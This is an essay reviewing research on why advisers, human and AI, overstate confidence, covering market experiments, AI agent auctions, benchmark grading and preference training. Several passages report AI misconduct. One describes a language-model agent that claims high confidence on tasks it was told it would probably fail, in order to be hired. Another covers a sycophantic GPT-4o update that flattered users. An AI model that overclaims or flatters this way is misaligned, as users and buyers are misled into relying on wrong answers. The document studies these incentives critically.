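Advisers may exaggerate because they misjudge their own knowledge or because they want an audience. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, separated these explanations by giving advisers evidence whose strength the researchers could measure. Two advisers competed for a client who was looking for a coin hidden in a black or a white urn. In each round, the client first chose an adviser, based on earlier advice and results. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and gave a confidence level from 1 to 5. Everyone saw both pieces of advice, and then the client opened the urn that the chosen adviser had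 named.

About 120 people played an adviser, while a computer controlled the rival adviser and the client. On average, they expressed far more confidence than the grid justified (1.56 standard deviations above zero). Part of this gap may come from how people use a five-point scale, or from misreading a grid shown so briefly. But neither explains why advisers exaggerated more when the client had ignored them. That difference was small (0.28 standard deviations), and about a third of the advisers showed the opposite pattern. Advisers exaggerated most when they had recently outperformed the rival and the client still ignored them. This was also true when Hertz and colleagues replaced the computer players with people, in 16 groups of three.

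Only the online participants earned a bonus for being chosen. The others received a fixed payment, so money can't be the whole reason for the exaggeration.

The pattern roughly fits a theory by Bayarri and DeGroot, which Hertz and colleagues set out to test. An adviser with no influence can win the client if bold advice proves right and loses nothing if it proves wrong. An adviser who already has the client does better to be cautious. This suggests that an AI provider with few customers has more reason to overclaim than the market leader. Markets with many new entrants would then produce more overconfidence than established markets, at least until the entrants have customers to lose.

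Advisers may also respond to a rival's confidence. *Blend in or stand out* used a later version of the game and found that advisers adjusted their advice to match their rival's, depending on how socially anxious they were. Matching could spread caution as easily as overconfidence, so the first popular products might influence how confident later ones are.

### Traders who bet on their own judgement

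In these experiments, other people bear most of the losses from advisers' mistakes. In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen studied people who bore their own losses. Eight participants in a laboratory market traded an asset over 14 paid periods of three minutes each. The asset paid either 300 or 100 points, with equal probability. Before trading, each participant saw two balls drawn from a bag. Each ball indicated the correct payoff 60% of the time if the signal was weak and 80% if it was strong.

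This design measures overconfidence exactly. A trader who sees two weak signals that both point to 300 should think 300 is 69% likely and value the asset at 238 points. If she values it at 258, she is overconfident by 20 points.

Wang and colleagues ran several kinds of market. In some periods every trader had weak signals, and in others every trader had strong ones. In two other kinds of market, half the traders had weak signals and half had strong ones. Traders in one of these knew about the split, while traders in the other knew only that other people's signals might be better or worse than their own. Wang and colleagues consider this last, ambiguous market the most realistic.

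Among experienced traders in the ambiguous market, each point of overconfidence reduced profit by about 4.3 points per period. A trader who was overconfident by 20 points would therefore earn about 86 points less per period than an otherwise similar trader with almost no overconfidence, who earned about 528.

Wang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in two of the other markets, those with only weak signals and those with a known split. Their printed equation supports this less clearly. It measures the effect in every other market as a difference from the ambiguous one, so the two coefficients have to be added together:

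| Market | Change in profit per point of overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone has weak signals | −1.4 |
| Everyone has strong signals | −2.4 |
| Half have each, and traders know this | +0.7 |
| Half have each, and traders don't know this | −4.3 |

On this reading, overconfidence helped in only one kind of market, and that gain is probably too small to distinguish from zero. It did much less harm in all three of these markets than in the ambiguous one, but that comparison rests on only six sessions with experienced traders, two of them in the ambiguous market. Inexperienced traders showed no significant loss from overconfidence in the ambiguous market.

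The experiment is only a partial test of the finance models in which overconfident traders outlast rational ones by taking larger positions. Wang and colleagues expected overconfident traders to trade more but found no evidence that they did. Traders also couldn't hold more than eight units or sell assets they didn't own, which limited how far they could act on a strong belief.

Trading did not noticeably reduce overconfidence either. By the end of trading, the combined signals usually pointed so strongly to one answer that traders had almost no room to be too certain of it, so Wang and colleagues could test for a change only in traders' guesses about how their profits would rank. But overrating one's rank had little or no correlation with overrating one's signal, so traders may have become more realistic about their signals even though the test did not show it.

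Losses couldn't drive traders out either, because everyone started each period with two new units of the asset and could borrow without interest. The closest thing to market selection was that the researchers invited only traders with above-average results back for the experienced sessions. Among valuations that were either too confident or not confident enough, 58% were too confident in the first sessions and 61% in the experienced ones. Selecting for profit doesn't seem to have removed overconfidence, though the difference is small and the comparison is rough.

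### Small prizes and short games

The participants had little money at stake. In Sah and colleagues' first study, one participant in 20 won $100, an average of $5 each, and Wang and colleagues paid about $30 for two hours. Larger stakes would give buyers more reason to check advice, but they might also make a confident adviser more reassuring. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), which draws on a Norwegian television game show, points out that research on advice relies mostly on students who have little or nothing to lose. It concludes that tightly controlled laboratory studies may not accurately show how people use advice when the stakes are high and the public is watching.

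The experiments also don't test long delays in feedback. Participants learned of a mistake within minutes or not at all, whereas a company might discover a flaw in an AI-written contract two years later. The witness experiment comes closest to such a delay, because the students formed an opinion before they learned of the mistake. They changed their minds easily, but they had not paid for anything, built their work around the witness or signed a contract.

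Short games also favour exaggeration, because a few answers reveal little about an adviser's accuracy. A participant had only eight rounds to judge four advisers, whereas a company choosing software for thousands of employees can score it on hundreds of questions before buying.

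## Experiments on which AI answers and AI agents get chosen

Researchers have recently run experiments like those with human advisers, but with an AI giving the advice. Some measure how much people like an answer, some whether they act on it, and a few whether they would use the product again. A change that raises one of these measures doesn't always raise the others. Software now makes some choices too, since auctions and routing programs can assign work to AI agents based on each agent's stated chance of success.

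### Liking an answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with AI responses prepared in advance. Some responses were true and some were hallucinations. For most participants, the AI also declined to answer two or four of the questions. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was roughly 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for hallucinations. Refusals scored about 1.2, or 1.9 if they were rare and came with a reason, such as conflicting information. Participants were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals even though they rated the hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than the true answers.

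On these figures, a provider that cared only about satisfaction with each response would never let its product say "I don't know". Even when an AI is 90% sure that its answer is wrong, giving the answer would lead to an average satisfaction of about 3.1, compared with 1.9 at best for abstaining.

At the end, participants also rated the AI as a whole on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again. Average scores did not differ significantly between the systems that refused and the one that never did, and with groups this large the study would probably have detected a gap of 0.3 points. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher. Most users seem to resent individual refusals without rating the product lower because of them. But saying you intend to use a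 product is much weaker evidence than paying for it, and the published score combines that item with the other 12.

The experiment also left out the main benefit of abstention, which is that the answers a system does give can be more reliable. In every version, half of the answers given were false, so participants correctly did not rate the answers from abstaining systems as more accurate. Users might give some credit to a product whose abstentions did reduce its errors, if they found out.

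### Acting on an answer

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are more willing to follow an AI's advice when it sometimes abstains. 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two decisions, and the instructions presented this as a deliberate policy of advising only where it would help. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when it advised everyone.

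| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made the self-rated experts more receptive. Acceptance fell among everyone else, but by too little to distinguish from zero. Weighted by group size, acceptance was between 64% and 65% with or without abstention. A provider selling to the general public would therefore have gained nothing overall, while one selling to professionals might have gained a lot.

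Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to reduced mental effort, since they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment. Another possible explanation is that some experts in the comparison group stopped listening to the AI because it had contradicted them for no good reason. In cases where the first group got no advice, the AI told the comparison group to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked another that was equally good.

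Users generally rely less on an AI's answer when it hedges, meaning that it answers but expresses doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which users accepted answers less often if they began with a phrase like "I'm not sure". In another experiment it reviews, stated confidence affected what people believed about an answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Hedging may also encourage checking. In a pilot reported by Sohn, Hong and Park in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, six participants opened the cited source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure", and 30% of the time otherwise. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result is consistent with Sah and colleagues' finding that confident human advisers discouraged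 people from paying for feedback.

People may also rely on AI answers because they want an answer of some kind. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI almost stopped withholding answers, although they were still free to. This happened even in a version with 310 participants where all of the AI's prepared answers were wrong. A product that abstains therefore withholds an answer that users were counting on.

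### What feedback on errors changes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered difficult reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser and could then change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The table shows how often the AI persuaded people.

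| | AI with a record of being right | AI with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants didn't see them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser with a perfect record was no more persuasive than one with a terrible record. The 10-point difference in the second row favours the bad adviser, but Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. With feedback, people mostly stopped listening to the bad adviser. They began with a lot of trust and lost it when they saw mistakes, rather than starting out sceptical and gaining trust.

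Feedback worked much less well when the AIs differed less in accuracy. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants after exclusions, some people had an AI that was right in half of its early conversations. The always-right AI moved people's confidence 14 points further towards its position than the half-right one did, but it did not change their answers significantly more often. The half-right and always-wrong AIs did not differ significantly on either measure. Four conversations are too few to reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 100% one, at least in a sample of this size.

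Jones and colleagues also found that people followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and other participants' advice 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers. Buyers therefore may not treat an AI's exaggeration exactly as they treat a person's. However, the experiment varied accuracy but did not separately vary how sure the AI sounded.

### Choosing an adviser

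Acting on an answer already on the screen differs from choosing where to get the next one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people read advice from several AI advisers and then selected one for new tasks. Between the two stages, their preferences shifted towards advisers whose recommendations matched their own values. They declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft something and 38% when it would act for them. The advisers differed in their decisions and reasoning, not their confidence, but the result suggests that ratings of sample answers may not reliably predict sales.

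These experiments show that people dislike refusals and rely less on hedged answers. But none of them had people pay for a blunt or a cautious version of the same AI product, or choose between the two after using both, so it is still mostly a guess whether either reaction makes a provider lose customers. The overall ratings in Nahar and colleagues' study suggest that the loss may be small.

### Confidence that rubs off on users

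*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people reported more confidence in their own decisions when the AI was highly certain. The difference was about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale (a partial eta squared of 0.12, usually considered a medium effect). Whether the AI's advice was correct made a difference of only about 0.14 points.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) used this influence to make people better calibrated. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They first practised with feedback, then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own estimates, and finally took a test without feedback or AI predictions. The AI was 94% accurate for everyone, but each group saw its predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which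 were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second group saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

Only the group with the cautious display became better calibrated. Its calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups stayed near 0.065. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The cautious display therefore did not make people better at recognising cancer, and they seem mainly to have learned from it to be less certain.

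The participants were right about 70% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who becomes as confident as an AI that is right 94% of the time will be overconfident, even though the AI is not. An earlier experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), tested whether an AI's confidence influenced that of 270 people in this way. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports that their confidence moved towards the AI's average and stayed there, which worsened calibration for the majority who had started out overconfident.

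This is a rare case in which an underconfident product helps its users. A market might not reward that benefit, because it appeared in a test without the AI, while buyers would compare products as they used them. The study also didn't include an overconfident AI, so it didn't measure how much one would harm users' own judgment.

### Agents that are paid when chosen

In the experiments described so far, the researchers fixed the AI's wording. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) let an AI agent choose how confident to sound. A user decides whether to do a task herself or pay the agent to try, and the agent collects its fee whether it succeeds or fails. The agent therefore gains from sounding sure now, but failures may damage its reputation and lead to less work later.

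Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in a two-period version of the game. If the user expects the agent to be honest, she will attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent can exaggerate without losing her trust. An agent that cares little enough about the future always exaggerates. Under some conditions, an agent does better by understating its confidence. The user sees the result only if she hires the agent, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by discouraging her from hiring it.

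A language model then played the agent and was told the true chance of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Since the model knew the odds, poor self-knowledge can't explain this. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own chances. But it often bluffed less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to hire it.

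The exaggeration destroyed 68% of what the user and agent could have gained from working together. A sophisticated user could recover less than a third of that loss by discounting the agent's reports. Lichtendahl and Winkler's decision maker could do better by inferring the forecasters' beliefs from their exaggerated reports. But if an agent says 90% whether its true chance is 50% or 70%, the user can't tell the two cases apart.

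The user in this game was a mathematical ideal that updates its beliefs perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show how often exaggeration would mislead real customers. It does show that a model will exaggerate when its instructions reward being hired.

### Bidding for programming tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also turned the forecasts in their MarketBench study of April 2026 into prices. All six models solved between 75% and 81% of the 93 programming tasks, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. A formula converted each forecast into a bid, which is the smallest payment for success at which the model would expect to break even:

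bid = [*cost* + *penalty* × (1 − *p*)] / *p*

Here *p* is the stated chance of success, *cost* is the expected cost of running the model, and *penalty* is the charge for failure, which Fradkin and Krishnan set at $2. If running each model costs $0.05, Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 92.9% gives a bid of about $0.21. GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, 80.6%, but its average forecast of 63.2% gives a bid of about $1.24.

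Each auction had only one bidder. The reserve price, the most that the buyer would pay, was drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the model bid less than that, it got the job and would receive the reserve price if it succeeded. A bid of $1.24 can never win, and at this cost and penalty, neither can a bid based on a forecast below about 68%. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions. GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, because its forecasts varied and a few were high enough. It lost the rest because its underconfidence made its bids too high, not because Gemini or any other rival underbid it.

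Gemini also had the highest reported profit, at $0.303 per task compared with $0.006 for GPT-5.2. Gemini's figure is probably too high, so it is weaker evidence that overconfidence is profitable than it appears. Fradkin and Krishnan say they calculated realized profit by checking the same bids against whether the model actually solved the task. They don't mention replacing the forecast running costs with the real ones, and Gemini used about 56,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per task after forecasting 1,800.

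The reported profit also seems too high to include the $2 penalty. If Gemini failed as often on the tasks it won as on the others, penalties would cost it about $0.33 per task. Its income could not exceed about $0.40, which would leave $0.07 at most.

The table below recalculates profit with every failure charged, assuming that each task costs $0.05 to attempt and that the model has an 80.6% chance of success regardless of its stated confidence.

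| Stated chance of success | Bid | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | $0.21 | 79% | $0.038 |
| 80.6% (accurate) | $0.54 | 46% | $0.084 |
| 76.5% | $0.68 | 32% | $0.077 |
| 63.2% | $1.24 | 0% | $0 |

The overconfident model gets the most work but earns less than half as much as a calibrated one. It still earns more than the very underconfident model, which gets no work. This auction favours overconfidence if models spread by winning jobs, but calibration if they spread by making money.

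Confidence matters so much here because of the penalty. Without it, forecasts of 92.9% and 63.2% would lead to bids of about 5 and 8 cents. With it, the bids are more than a dollar apart, because the overconfident model's bid includes little to cover the expected penalty. Charging for failure therefore helps overconfident bidders win work at first and hurts them only once they have to pay the penalties.

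Other agents have misjudged their own success rates by much more. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Under the same formula, such an agent would bid $0.66 for work on which it needs $7.32 to break even.

### When the models compete

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a system in which all six models competed for the same 50 tasks. Each task went to the bidder with the highest score, which depended on the bidder's price and its stated chance of success. To discourage exaggeration, the system fined failed bidders more if they had been more confident. But the score used the bidder's own forecast to estimate the chance of a fine, so the expected fine at a forecast of 92.9% was only about a quarter of that at 63.2%.

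The competing models solved 29 of the 50 tasks in one run and 23 in a repeat. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly, and so took tasks from models better suited to them. This is the most direct example here of a market choosing an overconfident AI over better ones, but the evidence is thin because chance may have contributed to the difference between the two runs.

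The group did somewhat better, solving 28 tasks, when each model received a summary of its past success rate and overconfidence before bidding. In the single-bidder auctions, a similar summary raised the models' average forecast from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual success rate of 79.0%, but average profit barely changed. The summary did little to help the models predict which tasks they would fail.

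Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that future markets should score bidders partly on how well their past forecasts matched their results, so that buyers don't have to take a 93% forecast at face value. This requires results that somebody can check, which many kinds of work lack, though programming tasks with automatic tests provide them.

### Why the surest answer tends to be overconfident

Choosing by confidence can produce overconfidence even if every product is calibrated. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and the buyer can't tell which is which. On an easy question, each product has a 75% chance of stating 80% confidence, and those answers are right 90% of the time. On a hard question, it has a 25% chance of stating 80% confidence, and those answers are right 50% of the time. Three quarters of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are therefore to easy questions, so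 it is perfectly calibrated at that level, with 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of those answers right.

Now suppose the buyer asks several products the same question and takes an answer stated at 80% if there is one. With ten products, at least one gives such an answer on almost every easy question, but also on 94% of hard ones. Nearly half of the 80% answers the buyer takes are then to hard questions, and only about 71% of the answers taken are right. With three products, 75% are right.

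The buyer is wrong to ignore the lower confidence reported by the other products. If only one of the ten reports 80% confidence, the question is almost certainly hard, and that product's answer has about a 50% chance of being right.

In October 2026, Zhuang, Su and colleagues measured this effect in *StartLux-Decision*. One AI model wrote several answers to the same problem, and another, called a verifier, estimated the probability that each was right. The system returned the answer with the highest estimate. Of the individual answers that one verifier rated 80% to 90% likely to be right, 92% were right. When the highest-rated of 32 answers fell in the same range, it was right only 78% of the time.

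Zhuang and colleagues calibrated the verifiers' probabilities on individual answers, then had the verifiers pick the best of 16. The probabilities for the chosen answers were too high in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier. This overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs where they varied that number.

They also prove that, under two assumptions, adding candidates can't raise accuracy at a given level of confidence. The assumptions are that easier problems tend to receive higher confidence, and that an answer with a given confidence is at least as likely to be right on an easier problem. Both hold in the example with ten products. Picking the most confident answer would not harm calibration if the other answers revealed nothing about how hard the problem was.

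These tests involved one verifier judging one model's answers, not rival companies' products. The same reasoning should apply to a person who asks several chatbots and believes the most confident one, or to a program that sends each question to whichever model reports the highest chance of being right. The reasoning does not apply to a buyer who picks a single product for everything. If all the products are calibrated on her questions, the one with the highest average confidence is also the most accurate, and its confidence still matches its accuracy after she chooses it.

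Calibrating the answers that survive selection, instead of all answers, can correct the error. Zhuang and colleagues did this using the winning score, the average score and the number of candidates. Across 184 settings, including some where systems pass doubtful questions to a second stage, the correction reduced the largest overstatement from 20.5 percentage points to 2.1. It worked less well on unfamiliar data, where overconfidence of up to 6.1 points remained.

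A provider can't make this correction alone when the candidates come from competing firms, because it doesn't know which rivals the buyer consulted or how much confidence their answers expressed. The buyer, or whoever runs the routing program, would have to record which answers it chose and how they turned out.

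## Benchmarks and training as selection before sale

AI providers choose which models to sell before customers see them. A provider trains many versions of a model, compares them on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and on people's ratings, and releases the ones that do well. These comparisons act as a first market, because customers never get to buy the versions that do poorly, however useful those might have been.

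Benchmarks give almost immediate feedback, because whoever runs one already has the answers. They still often fail to eliminate overconfidence, because most of them score a wrong answer no lower than no answer. Slow feedback is therefore not the only reason overconfidence is rewarded.

### Scores that reward guessing

A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model's expected score is highest if it always guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is a large part of why hallucinations persist.

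The errors start earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Some facts in that collection follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such a model isn't necessarily overconfident, since it may spread its probability thinly over many dates. Later training could teach it to say it doesn't know, but only if that training rewards doing so.

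Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

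OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show their scores recalculated with different penalties for a wrong answer.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
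| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

By the usual measure, the older o4-mini is slightly better than the newer model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. It stays ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the credit for a right one. With a substantial penalty, both models would score below zero, the score a program would get by answering "I don't know" to every question.

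The paper's 2026 *Nature* version adds a test on four frontier models. A fix for hallucination lowered both their errors and their accuracy, so a provider choosing by accuracy would have rejected it. Once the test stated a penalty for wrong answers, the models did better with the fix than without it.

All this shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the overconfidence in today's products it explains. A model could also guess without sounding certain, by answering every question and telling the reader which answers were guesses, if the grader accepted that. Kalai and colleagues think that bluffing becomes a habit because models are always in "test-taking" mode. This is plausible, but an experiment that trained the same model under both kinds of grading would make the argument stronger.

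### Stating the price of an error

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstention earns nothing. A model with a chance *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. With *L* = 0, the threshold is zero, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The buyer in the earlier example, who needed to be 80% sure before acting, has an *L* of 4.

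Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. (Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) If the instructions don't state the penalty, a provider has to guess how cautious to make its model, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. If they do, the same model can answer freely in a pub quiz and hold back on a question about drug doses. They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks people already follow, because a separate hallucination test would be outnumbered by benchmarks that still reward guessing.

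*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to announced payoffs without retraining. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence. It also asked the model how confident it was and listed principles about honesty and evidence. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The scores are calculated from the published rates, with abstention worth zero.

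| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45% | 52% | 45 | −6 | −110 |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 36% | 20% | 36 | 16 | −24 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 23% | 6% | 23 | 16 | 3 |

The full prompt removed about three fifths of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones. Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for abstaining had the largest effect of the three components. The same model can therefore behave quite differently depending on what it has been told about the penalty for errors, and it behaves worst on a plain benchmark.

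GPT-5 mini still answered too often. If its confidence estimates had been accurate and it had kept to the 70% threshold, more than 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64.5% were. Announcing a penalty can't correct inaccurate confidence estimates. For this model, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt, with 32% of the remaining answers wrong instead of 36%. The vaguer instruction to admit uncertainty had unpredictable effects, and made a small Llama model abstain on 99.8% of the questions.

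### What human raters reward

Many providers also train their models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the main model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually judge an answer immediately, often without checking it, much like the experimental participants who never saw whether advice was right.

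Even a slight preference for confidence among raters can greatly reduce how often a trained model hedges. Suppose raters prefer a flat answer to a hedged version of it 60% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the flat version's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A common form of training multiplies the odds of the flat version by *e*^(gap/*β*), where the gap is this difference in reward and *β* sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With *β* = 0.1, the odds rise almost 58-fold, so a model that used to hedge half the time now hedges less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the hedged version.

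Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included a related example, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning.

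Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters recognise many of those errors, but they are less able to notice when an answer about an unfamiliar subject is overconfident.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubtful ideas. OpenAI explained in May that part of the cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the favourable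 results.

Sycophancy and overconfidence are different faults, although praising a user's bad business plan as brilliant shows both. The case is relevant because the first market selected a version that the public then rejected within days. The public could react that quickly because excessive flattery is obvious in a screenshot. Users can't as easily share evidence that a model gave 90% confidence when it should have given 75%, so a similar mistake about confidence could last much longer.

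### An early reading from a betting exchange

Stated confidence can be measured directly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. The outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The prompt told the models to be calibrated.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Gap in points |
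|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

Every model was overconfident. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

Nel's headline results look far worse, including an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 39.5 points for GPT-5.2 and an accuracy of only 34% when it was more than 90% confident. These figures probably come from misreading the model's answers. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was yes, and GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 for 299 of the 300 questions. If it had expected yes almost every time, it would have been right about 40% of the time, because the answer was yes that often. It was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered no and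 then reported how sure it was of that answer. The table above avoids this problem because it uses the model's confidence in whichever answer it favoured.

The same confusion undermines Nel's conclusions that extended reasoning damages calibration and that four of the five models forecast worse than someone who said 40% every time. The models are still moderately overconfident, to a degree that varies a lot between providers, while their accuracy varies by only five points. Buyers and benchmarks that use only accuracy will barely distinguish between these models. Nel suggests that human feedback pushes models towards confidence, but didn't test this.

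### Benchmarks that subtract wrong answers

All five of those models are now old, and more recent evidence mostly concerns whether a model abstains when it should. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It consists of difficult factual questions, and a model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so *L* is 1. The best models at launch scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 33.

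Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, with a score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The revision dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since April is probably larger than the difference in scores.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. The rest are abstentions and partly right answers. A rate of 90% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 90% of the questions it did not get right, not that 90% of all its answers were false. The lowest rate fell from 17% in April to 4% in the revised version, where Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate. But a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Argon is not among the top three on net score,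 which implies that it got no more than about 48% of the questions right.

The published figures can also be used to compare Carbon with Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy. Some of the numbers below are calculated from the definitions, and rounding affects them slightly.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly right | 37 | 10 |
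| Score, *L* = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score, *L* = 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher under ordinary grading, either because it has more knowledge or because it guesses well. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. A buyer who can easily check answers may reasonably choose Fable 5.1, but Carbon would be better for one who acts on them unchecked.

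According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, larger models are much more accurate on the benchmark, but their hallucination rates are not lower. Some small models beat much larger ones on net score. This suggests that a model's caution depends largely on how its provider trains it and which version the provider releases, so the provider's incentives matter.

### Competing on caution

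Google sharply reduced its models' hallucination rates within a year. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with a hallucination rate of 88%, because its correct answers made up for its many wrong guesses. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* criticised it for bluffing when it lacked an answer. Google's later models Argon and Carbon had rates of 4% and 11%. If competition pushed providers only towards overconfidence, a leading provider would not have cut hallucination this much.

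A low hallucination rate has also become a selling point. Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. When Carbon came out in November, the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called it the least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower.

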